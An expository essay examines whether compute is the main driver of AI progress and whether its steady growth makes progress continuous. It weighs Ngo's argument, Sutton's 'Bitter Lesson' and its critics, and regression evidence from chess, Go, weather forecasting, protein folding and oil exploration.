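# Compute as the Main Driver of AI Progress, and Whether Its Growth Makes That Progress Continuous

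## The argument, its premises and its terms

Compute is the computing power used for AI, measured in arithmetic operations or in the chips that perform them. AI systems have grown more capable as developers have used more compute, and one argument about the future of AI builds on these two trends. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, stated the argument in his 2020 report *AGI Safety from First Principles*. He wrote that the availability of compute is "on some views" the key driver of progress in AI, and that it increases fairly continuously. If so, AI should also advance continuously, without sudden leaps.

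Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks, and takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly that level to far beyond it. Some writers expect capability to jump before AI has transformed the world, so that nobody has had much practice in living with slightly weaker systems. Ngo's sentence addresses the fear of such a jump. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, connects it with two dangers: one party could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a great deal could depend on the release of a single system.

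Ngo gave two other arguments for the same conclusion. One is that many researchers will try to build general abilities into their systems and will gradually get better at it, so no team is likely to find a huge gain that all the others have missed. Ngo published colleagues' comments on his draft in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, where Max Daniel spelled out the reasoning. When many actors compete to maximise some quantity, the highest value among them rises gradually. AI developers compete to maximise the intelligence of their systems, so the top level of machine intelligence will rise gradually. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that animal species had competed too, and humans had still pulled far ahead. Max Daniel answered that evolution is a poor example of competition over intelligence, because natural selection rewards the spread of genes, and for most species speed, camouflage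 or more offspring may help more with that than a larger brain. Kokotajlo maintained his objection but agreed that human intelligence had evolved gradually, though fast enough to leave every other species behind.

The remaining argument is from the low base rate of sudden jumps in technology. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, measures these jumps in years. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the earlier trend, and its size as the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. For example, the ratings of the best chess programs rose sharply in 2007, by a bit more than five years' worth of progress at the previous rate. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare across technologies. The group had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, though it had not finished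 looking. It excludes the first appearance of something, because going from none to one counts as infinitely many years of progress by this measure and is usually unimportant.

The arguments from competition and from the base rate would apply to almost any valuable technology. The argument from compute is more specific because it is based on a measurable cause of progress, which makes it easier to test.

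### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Compute is the key driver of AI progress.
2. The compute available for AI grows fairly continuously.
3. Capability responds smoothly to compute, so that a small addition of compute never brings an enormous gain in capability.
4. No other input to AI progress jumps.

Therefore AI capability progresses continuously.

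Ngo stated only the first two. He reported the claim that compute is the key driver as a view that others hold. The usual source for that view is Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Two years after his report, Ngo was sympathetic but undecided in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He said that neural networks had kept improving for some 70 years with more compute and relatively few big changes to the algorithms, so AGI might not need a new paradigm. But he also said that some clever algorithms are plainly useful and hard for a network to learn by itself, and he felt "very uncertain" about how much algorithmic progress further scaling would need.

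The argument depends heavily on its two unstated premises. If AI systems were useless below some threshold and brilliant just above it, their capability would jump even if compute grew smoothly. People who expect something like this often point to human brains, which seem to do vastly more than those of other apes without being vastly larger. AI Impacts reasonably replies that if extra hardware brought such disproportionate gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it at every earlier stage. This reply assumes that extra hardware would bring those gains all along, so it does little to rule out a threshold that appears only when someone finds the right algorithm.

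*4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) lists the usual inputs to AI progress: compute, data and algorithms. If data and algorithms can improve suddenly, steady growth in compute does not guarantee steady progress, so the argument also needs a premise about those two inputs.

How much this matters depends on compute's share of progress. Suppose that the contributions add up, and that compute supplies nine-tenths of each year's progress and better algorithms the other tenth. A discontinuity of ten years that came from algorithms alone would then need 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in one step. If algorithms supply half of each year's progress, 20 years' worth is enough. So the larger compute's share, the less the argument has to assume about everything else. If that share is modest, the argument depends mostly on the premise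 that nothing else jumps, which Ngo's sentence does not support.

### What "key driver" might mean

People who call compute the key driver of AI progress may mean that it accounts for the largest share of past gains, that progress would stop without it, or that it predicts progress better than anything else does. These claims are easily confused, but one can be true while another is false.

Compute's importance can mean how well it predicts progress, how much of the recent progress it explains, or whether developers can do without it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave different answers to these questions in a single statement in December 2026. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he said that compute tracks the advance of the most capable models less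 closely than outsiders expect, that much of the recent gain had come from better algorithms, and that compute nevertheless remained an important foundation of AI research and development.

Ngo's argument needs more than the premise that compute is indispensable to AI development. Electricity is also indispensable, and its supply grows smoothly, but it doesn't follow that AI must progress smoothly. An indispensable input limits how far AI can progress. Within that limit, progress can still be sudden, for instance when somebody learns to use compute that had been idle.

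The arithmetic above shows why a large share of past gains gives the argument better support, but that share is a fact about the past and can change. Compute's ability to predict capability comes closest to what the argument needs, because a tight relation between the two would already include the premise that capability responds smoothly to compute. But if compute and algorithms have both grown steadily over the same years, either will predict capability well, even the one that contributes less. The relation then holds as long as both keep growing at their usual rates, and the fear Ngo was answering is that something will depart from its usual rate.

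### Measuring compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of FLOP, and a very large run takes about 10^26. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about three thousand years to complete such a run, while ten thousand of these chips working without a pause would need just under four months.

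Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. Developers also use their chips to test ideas in experiments, and some of those ideas may never reach a released model. "Available compute" can therefore mean the operations in one training run, the chips one company owns or all the AI chips in the world, and these may grow at different rates.

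Training a language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, at this second stage. Both stages use compute, but their effects differ enough that a measure of one stage's effects can miss the other's entirely.

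Because compute has grown by such large factors, researchers nearly always plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed amount, usually ten, instead of adding a fixed amount. Steady exponential growth, which curves ever more steeply upward on an ordinary scale, becomes a straight line. When people call growth in AI "smooth" or "steady", they often mean a line of this kind, whether for raw training compute or for effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms.

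### Measuring capability

Capability is harder to count, and three measures dominate the discussion.

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. For each piece of text, the model gives some probability p to what actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, so lower is better. It is often restated as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A model that always gave the correct continuation a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pretraining loss does not measure anything that reinforcement learning adds later.

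The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, starts from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Any one benchmark is informative only for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, got round this by stitching about 40 benchmarks together and using them to rate about 200 models. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

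score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). With a slope of 1, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, about 88% if it is two units above and about 27% if it is one unit below. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the recorded scores at once. The units are arbitrary: the scale first put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.7 and later at 150. And a single number for capability is a simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. It also inherits the defects of its benchmarks, which developers can aim at and which seldom capture the mess of real work.

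Loss and the ECI can diverge sharply. Kaplan compared them for several OpenAI models, using Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but their scores on the capability index differ by more than 15 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third on the index. Reinforcement learning can greatly increase capability without changing pretraining loss, so a smooth loss curve over the years would not by itself show that capability had risen smoothly.

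The time horizon expresses a model's capability as a length of time. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks for which it has human working times, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate, often 50%. A 50% horizon of two hours means the model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

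### Continuous, fast and sudden

Continuous progress need not be slow. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years without ever jumping. Ngo says his arguments allow for an increasing pace. In his replies to comments on his draft, he called a takeoff of less than a decade fairly plausible and said that his wider case about AI risk did not depend much on whether it took a month or a decade. He told AXRP that he expected a noticeable ramp-up to AGI but could not say whether it would last more than a couple of years, and that it might well be over before governments could respond. Even someone who fully accepts the argument from compute therefore cannot count on ample warning.

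Progress can also speed up without a jump, as it did around the time models trained to reason at length emerged. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising 90% faster.

A second acceleration, at Anthropic in 2026, bears directly on the argument. In May, Todd still thought that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). By November, METR had investigated the company for 11 weeks and found that its models' AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The article quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not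 the cause. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence that Anthropic kept confidential allowed more than one reading.

A developer that makes two years of progress in one year is about a year ahead of its old trend. That gain is spread over several models and is far smaller than a ten-year discontinuity, so Ngo's conclusion still holds. His reason for it is less well supported, because the pace nearly doubled without a matching change in the growth of compute. The result could still be drastic, since Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if such acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

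Single models can also get ahead of the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a 2026 post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives its estimate in its title. That estimate puts the model about half a year ahead of schedule, which is a real step but a small one by the standard of AI Impacts.

All such figures depend on which trend line one extends. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. Over the same years, the ECI rises in a shallow straight line while the time horizon shoots upward, and he regards the two as essentially the same graph with a transformed vertical axis. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every six months and stands at one hour, and a new model reaches 16 hours. Someone who extends the exponential trend counts four doublings, or two years of progress.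 Someone who extends a straight line through the past year's gain, from a quarter of an hour to one hour, counts 20 years. Lewis observes that, measured in plain hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress AI had made before it. The exponential is the sensible choice here because it fits the past data and the straight line does not. But the data can settle the choice only when a trend is long and regular, and many trends in AI are neither.

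## What Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" claims

Rich Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, for which he and Andrew Barto shared the 2024 Turing Award. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. His short essay argues from history about which kind of method works best and contains no measurements. It supports Ngo's first premise less than one might expect.

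### The reasoning

Sutton starts from a generalisation of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In his version, the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. Most researchers have nevertheless worked as if the computation available to their systems would never grow. That assumption is nearly true over a single project. If the cost halves every two years, it falls by a factor of less than three during a three-year project, but about a thousandfold over 20 years. Researchers who want a better result before the project ends will therefore turn to what people already know about the problem.

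Sutton says that building in this knowledge always helps in the short term and that researchers find it satisfying, but later the gains level off and the knowledge can even hold back further progress. He thinks using human knowledge and using heavy computation need not conflict in principle. In practice, they compete for researchers' time, and researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in. Hand-built knowledge also complicates a system in ways that make it less suited to general methods. Sutton thinks the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space and objects, are too complex to write down fully, so developers should build in only the means of discovering them.

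Search and learning are the methods that win. A program searches when it works through many possible courses of action, such as the moves and replies in a chess game, to find a good one. It learns when it adjusts itself in response to data or to its own experience. Both can use almost any amount of computation, because a program can look further ahead or train for longer. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton recalled that AI researchers used to call such general techniques "weak" methods and systems with human knowledge in them "strong". He thinks the weak methods have "totally won".

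Long before Sutton, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tied the future of AI to the price of hardware. In 1998 he estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10^14 instructions a second, and he expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. Sutton instead used falling hardware prices to explain why some lines of research had beaten others, and he gave no dates.

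### The four cases

In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Sutton attributes the victory to massive, deep search on special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game. They were dismayed, and protested that brute force was not a general strategy and that people did not play chess that way. Sutton sees this as a fairly simple method with a lot of computation beating a sophisticated one with less.

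In notes on the essay, however, Michael Nielsen regards Deep Blue as a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. He points out that it examined about 200 million positions a second but judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of them drawn from expert knowledge of chess. One rule gave a rook about half the usual credit for a file (a column of the board) when the pawn blocking it could capture an enemy pawn. According to Deep Blue's developers, that rule was critical in the second game of the match. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built two decades later, fits Sutton's account much better because it started with only the rules and learned by playing. But Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

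*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, a 2025 post, notes that Stockfish, the top chess program since 2020, pairs a clever search algorithm with a small learned network, so it is not a pure case of a general method that exploits computation. The learned network made up for a weakness in the judgements that Stockfish's human developers had written in, as Sutton would have predicted. But much of the program's strength still comes from how efficiently it searches, which makes it a partial counterexample.

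The same pattern appeared in the board game Go 20 years later. Researchers first put enormous effort into avoiding search by exploiting human knowledge and special features of the game, and Sutton says all of it proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search effectively at scale. Go programs can also learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is, by playing against themselves. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion-level Go program, was in some sense a scaled-up TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that had learned in a similar way. He added that AlphaGo's search was new.

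Sutton extends the lesson beyond games with the example of speech recognition. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate from data how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. The statistical entrants did far more computation and won. Over several decades, statistics came to dominate all of language processing. Sutton presents deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, as the latest step in the same direction.

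In computer vision, early researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed features. Sutton says that researchers have since discarded all of these methods and that modern networks perform much better. But he acknowledges that these networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. So even his own example of the lesson includes some structure that people built in.

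### What Sutton leaves open

Sutton compares types of methods over decades. He doesn't divide progress between compute and algorithms, but his wording suggests that he thinks both are necessary. In the passage on speech, he writes that massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Cheaper chips would not have supplied that means. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) states directly that more computation can improve a given model, but that long-run gains in performance generally don't come from computation alone. Sutton seems to agree, since he said in a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", provided these scale with computation.

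He doesn't claim that progress is smooth either. In his summary of the history, the human-knowledge approach reaches a plateau and then "breakthrough progress eventually arrives" from the opposing approach. That could describe a jump or a gradual overtaking. Suppose a program full of expert rules has levelled off at 60 points on some test, while a search program starts at 30 and gains three points a year as computers get faster. After ten years the search program draws level, and from then on the best score rises by three points a year. The best score starts rising without ever jumping, even though the search program has completely overtaken the expert rules.

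If nobody had been working on the search program, the extra compute would have sat idle until someone found a use for it, and the best score might then have jumped. Sutton's account also allows for this. He says the change in language processing came "gradually over decades", which suggests smooth progress, but he gives no performance figures that would show whether progress in any of his cases was smooth or came in jumps.

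Of the three meanings of "key driver", Sutton best supports the claim that compute is indispensable. If methods that don't draw on growing compute eventually level off, progress would stall without more of it. He gives much weaker support to the claim that compute predicts progress. We may be able to infer from his history which kind of method will win "ultimately", but not how good the best system will be next year. As Nielsen complains, "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred.

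Sutton calls the falling cost of computation "the ultimate reason" for his lesson, but he doesn't show that compute accounts for most of the gains. On his account, compute and method work together, and neither a search algorithm nor a computer achieves much without the other. Their contributions can still be compared if they multiply. If compute had grown a hundredfold while better algorithms made each operation ten times as useful, compute would account for two-thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, since 100 is two factors of ten and 10 is one. That calculation needs figures for both, and Sutton gives neither. His essay alone shows that AI needs compute, which is not enough to support Ngo's conclusion.

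### Brooks and the human contribution

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He thinks AI still relies on human ingenuity, which has moved to places where Sutton doesn't count it. His first example is convolution, in which people design the network around the fact that an object may appear anywhere in the frame. Making the network learn this would take many times more computation.

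Brooks makes a similar point about training data. One network, trained for self-driving cars, mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks says no person would do that, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. People can recognise a colour under very different lighting, but the network had no such ability built in. Developers could collect and label more images until it learned, but he regards this as another way of building in knowledge. People also have to design the network and its training.

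Later research partly answers the first of these points. Lydia Nottingham's *The Bitter Lesson six years on* describes image networks that use attention, a mechanism that learns which parts of the input to relate to one another. These networks outperformed ones with hand-crafted assumptions about space. In speech, wav2vec 2.0 learned its own representation of sound, which replaced features that engineers had designed. Brooks had called it pedantic to make a network learn such things, but it proved worthwhile once developers had enough scale. His broader complaint still holds, because researchers invented attention and still had to work out how to train these networks.

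Brooks also objects to the cost. By 2019 only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks then in use, and some chip designers were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. Designers were responding with special-purpose chips, which take human ingenuity to design and suit only particular kinds of network. Nielsen accepts that Moore's law is fading and that the lesson is losing force as a result, but he guesses that computing power per unit of cost could still grow by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. He expects specialised chips and vertically stacked circuits to help, and many more organisations to spend millions on training.

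The growth in spending matters for Ngo's second premise because the compute available to a developer depends on its budget as well as on the price of computation. Its compute can grow rapidly while prices hardly move, or stagnate while prices fall. Sutton's argument is about price, so his appeal to Moore's law does not show that available compute will grow smoothly.

Brooks concludes that a fair comparison of methods must count everything each method requires, including human ingenuity. This only slightly weakens Sutton's argument, since he never said that algorithms need no human design. It is a stronger objection to the claim that compute is the dominant cause of progress, because the invention of better networks and training methods does not obviously follow the growth of hardware.

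### Other problems, and other inputs

Nielsen doubts that the lesson holds for every problem. Factoring large numbers into primes has gained far more from human understanding than from Moore's law, and no one uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator. Nielsen suspects that dismissing these examples as not AI problems defines AI as whatever people have trouble solving by understanding it, in which case the lesson is bound to look true.

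He also quotes researchers who apply machine learning to physics. The physicist Kyle Cranmer says that some problems are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the symmetries of the physical system. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggests that the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. That restriction is sensible, and Sutton's cases of speech and vision still fit within it. Everyday language and judgement matter a great deal for AGI, and nobody has a theory of them as exact as a physical symmetry.

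A more serious omission is data, which Sutton mentions only in passing. In *Big Data & Deep Learning* (2015), the machine-learning researcher Max Welling, who later published a reply to Sutton's essay, described exponential growth laws for computing power, data volume and model capacity. If all three grew together, it is hard to tell from the history of AI which of them drove the progress. Compute also can't always replace data. A system with plenty of examples can work with few built-in assumptions, but when examples are scarce, people have to supply the missing knowledge.

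Computer-vision researcher Alexei Efros calls data the "unsung hero" of the AI revolution. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* illustrates his view with the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers claim to make soup from stones while the villagers supply all the vegetables.

Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, explains why the omission is easy to miss. Sutton starts with chess and Go, where a program that needs more examples can produce them with computation alone, by playing more games against itself. Text is different because someone has to write it.

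Rogers also distinguishes two readings of the lesson. The "soft" reading is that approaches built on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches built on computation. The "hard" reading is that scale is all you need, which she doubts many language researchers seriously believe. Sutton's essay supports the soft reading, but Ngo's first premise depends on something closer to the hard one.

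### Sutton on large language models

Many people regard large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, as the lesson's greatest success. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* attributes the achievements of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-6 mainly to scale. But it counts more data as part of scale and doesn't break down the gains, so it can't show that compute was the main cause.

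Sutton has been much less sure. He told Patel in September 2025 that it was an "interesting question" whether LLMs are a case of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, but they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. The more of that knowledge developers add, the better the models do, "so it feels good". This is the early stage of the pattern in his essay, and he expects the later stage to follow, when systems that learn from their own experience scale further and overtake the ones that learned from people.

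By 2026 Sutton had settled on calling LLMs both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. Training on the internet let developers use far more computation than before, with great success, but LLMs may become a negative example because the internet is finite and the world is vastly larger than what people have recorded there. He calls LLMs an "amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, but estimates that language makes up perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

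Developers have responded to the shortage of human text with synthetic data, which is text or simulated experience that computers generate. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is "a big mistake", because any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at the new company Oak Lab, added that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data is good.

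The evidence on synthetic data is more favorable than Sutton's view of it. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data...* cites research in which models got worse when trained repeatedly on their own output. It also cites later work by Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that this happens when synthetic data replaces human data but not when it is added to human data. In mathematics and programming, a computer can also often check whether a generated answer is right. Sutton already treats mathematics as a special case because its rules are known in advance, as they are in Go. So the success of LLMs in mathematics does little to refute him, though it does show how far a system that starts from human text can go.

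Critics also question whether abandoning human text would be wise. Patel suggested that LLMs could serve as the base on which later systems learn from experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge had been possible in every case of the bitter lesson, but in practice had always turned out badly because people became locked into that approach. OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson’s Bitter Lesson* objects that imitating people saves an extraordinary amount of computation, because a system that learned everything afresh would have to rediscover what evolution and human culture have already found. If that is right, human text has substituted for a huge amount of compute, and LLM progress owes correspondingly less to the compute that developers actually used.

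None of this means that Sutton supports Ngo's first premise. IBM's 2025 article *O homem que ensinou a IA a aprender* reports his view that more computation helps but is not the central ingredient of intelligence. He expects real progress to come from better learning algorithms. He also told Patel that the bitter lesson was an "empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not apply to the next 70 years.

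His present plans are even harder to reconcile with an argument for continuity. Sutton and Javed want to build a mind that has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), never stops learning, and runs on 20 watts. They think this could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton reasons that Moore's law brings roughly a hundredfold improvement in ten years, so the goal is plausible if the same system could run on 2,000 watts today. Javed thinks that with the right algorithm it could run on less.

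Nobody has built such a system, and its proponents have every reason to be optimistic. But if they are right, the hardware already exists and only the algorithm is missing. Once someone found the algorithm, a data centre that supplies 100 megawatts to its chips could run 50,000 of these systems at 2,000 watts each. Javed also expects the new approach to do worse than existing models at first, and he thinks the big laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that. A small group might therefore develop it for years without affecting any record of the best AI systems, until it overtook them.

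## How closely performance has followed compute

Sutton gave no figures for how performance rises with compute. Historical records provide some, as do experiments in which researchers train many models by the same method but vary their size and data. The records show a close relation between compute and performance, but they mix the effects of faster computers and better software. The experiments separate these effects, though mainly for a model's average error in predicting text.

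### Five fields over several decades

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power. The line's slope is the performance gain associated with a tenfold increase in compute. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. R² is 100% if every system lies exactly on the line and 0% if knowing a system's compute doesn't help predict its performance.

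The chess records run from a 1957 program by Alex Bernstein to the 2019 world computer championship. Playing strength is measured in Elo points, a rating scale on which only differences matter. A player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80% of the points in their games. The measure for weather is the average error in temperature forecasts by NOAA, the US government's weather and ocean agency. For protein folding, it is a score from 0 to 100 for how well a predicted shape matches the real one, and for oil, it is how often BP's exploratory offshore wells succeeded.

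| Field | Gain with ten times the compute | R² | Yearly growth in compute | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% | 104 |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 0.30 to 0.36 °F less error | 73–94% | 51% | 18 to 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more success | 85% | 70% | 33 |

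The evidence is much better for some fields than for others. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and could work out the computing power of only five systems. They meant to study four oil companies but dropped three, including Chevron, whose drilling success often swung between 0 and 100% from one year to the next. They also removed the trend over time from BP's results, because drilling gets harder as the easy sites run out. Compute therefore accounts for 85% of the variation that remained after this adjustment.

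In some of these fields, it is easy to see why performance should follow the logarithm of compute. If each side in a chess game has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead (counting both sides) means examining 10,000 positions. Looking six ahead means examining a million, so two extra moves require a hundred times the computation. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and doubling the resolution takes about eight times the computation.

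### Working through the chess figures

The computing power of chess programs, measured in positions examined per second, grew 38% a year, a factor of 10^0.14. Each tenfold increase is associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, so a year's growth should bring 0.14 × 242 ≈ 34 points. Programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year. By this estimate, growth in compute matches about 90% of the yearly gain, leaving fewer than four points for other factors.

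The 90% is close to the R² of 88%, but it measures the share of the average gain that the line predicts, while R² measures how tightly the programs cluster around the line. In Go, compute grew by a factor of 10^0.29 a year, which at 246 points per factor of ten predicts a gain of 71 points a year. The actual average was 84, although that figure goes back to the 1970s and the compute data only to 1990. The line thus predicts about 85% of the yearly gain, yet R² is only 49%, because programs with similar hardware differed greatly in strength. Thompson and colleagues mistakenly present their R² figures as the share of the improvement that compute explains, which for Go would be only about half.

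The same calculation is very accurate for weather forecasts. NOAA's compute grew by a factor of 10^0.18 a year between 1972 and 2017, so the error in its three-day forecasts should have fallen by about 2.7 °F. It fell by 2.8 °F, from 5.8 °F to 3.0 °F.

### Two things improving at once

These calculations assume that compute caused the gains. But software improved over the same decades, and a regression on compute alone can't separate the two effects. Suppose faster computers had added 17.6 Elo points a year to chess programs and better ideas had added 20, both at a steady pace. Total strength would have risen by 37.6 points for every increase of 0.14 in the base-10 logarithm of compute. The regression would show a gain of about 269 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an R² near 100%. Compute would appear to explain all of the improvement, although it had caused less than half.

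The chess data also count some software progress as compute, because a program examines more positions per second when it runs on a faster chip or when a programmer writes faster code. Weather forecasting has also gained from satellites and other instruments, but the regression has no separate term for them.

Thompson and colleagues partly concede the point. They conclude that computing power accounts for at least half of all improvement, but add in brackets "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". In 2006, for example, Go programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations. Two years later the creators of the program MoGo ran it on supercomputers. The new algorithm had made the extra hardware worth using, but the regression attributes the whole gain to compute.

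A standard check for this problem is to compare changes from one observation to the next instead of levels, so that two quantities don't appear related merely because both rose over the same decades. When Thompson and colleagues did this for chess, the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in compute fell from 242 Elo points to 93, and R² fell from 88% to 3%. The relation was stronger in Go, with a gain of 209 points and an R² of 24%. In weather, only the three-day forecasts still showed a clear relation. The check can miss delayed effects, and programmers may need years to make full use of new hardware, so these low figures don't mean that compute matters little. But the close fit in chess does come almost entirely from the long trend, which compute shares with software.

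The paper defends its causal reading with experiments from the fields themselves. NOAA can test the value of doubling a computer's speed by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on faster computers, presumably because they work. This is good evidence that more compute improves results, but it doesn't show how much of the past improvement came from compute.

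The paper reports a protein-folding experiment that comes closer to answering this. The team behind Rosetta@home, which runs its calculations on volunteers' computers, applied more compute to the same prediction problems with the same software. On the hardest proteins, the fitted gain from ten times the compute was 0.3 points out of 100 (the paper's text gives it as 3%). Even 3 points would be less than half of the 6.7 in the historical record. The comparison is imperfect because Rosetta used the compute to generate more candidate structures, while DeepMind's AlphaFold systems used theirs largely to train neural networks. But that is a difference in method, and the historical figure includes its effect.

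### New chess programs on old computers

Chess allows a cleaner test, because old and new programs can still play each other at any speed. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a study cited by Thompson and colleagues, Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, could examine. Hippke estimated its rating at each speed from about 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and older programs, then worked out which processors could have reached that speed. Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov's rating of 2,850 on a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop chip from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov with a supercomputer.

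This was a simulation, and Hippke later revised the date. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) uses Stockfish's recorded speeds on real old computers and concludes that Stockfish would have needed a good home computer from 1997 to play at Kasparov's level. Programs of the time didn't reach that level on home computers until around 2006. The revised date is still rough, because the match between speeds and years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few.

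Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the regression. At the average pace of 37.6 Elo points a year, the home-computer programs of 1997 were about 340 points below their 2006 level. Stockfish 8, released in 2016, made up that difference on 1997 hardware through better software alone. The regression attributes fewer than four points a year to everything other than compute, or only about 70 points from 1997 to 2016.

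Stockfish 8 played at about Kasparov's level when it examined roughly 100,000 positions per move. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, so it got through that many in less than a thousandth of a second. Stockfish's and Kasparov's ratings come from different pools of opponents, but no plausible correction for that would close the gap between the two programs.

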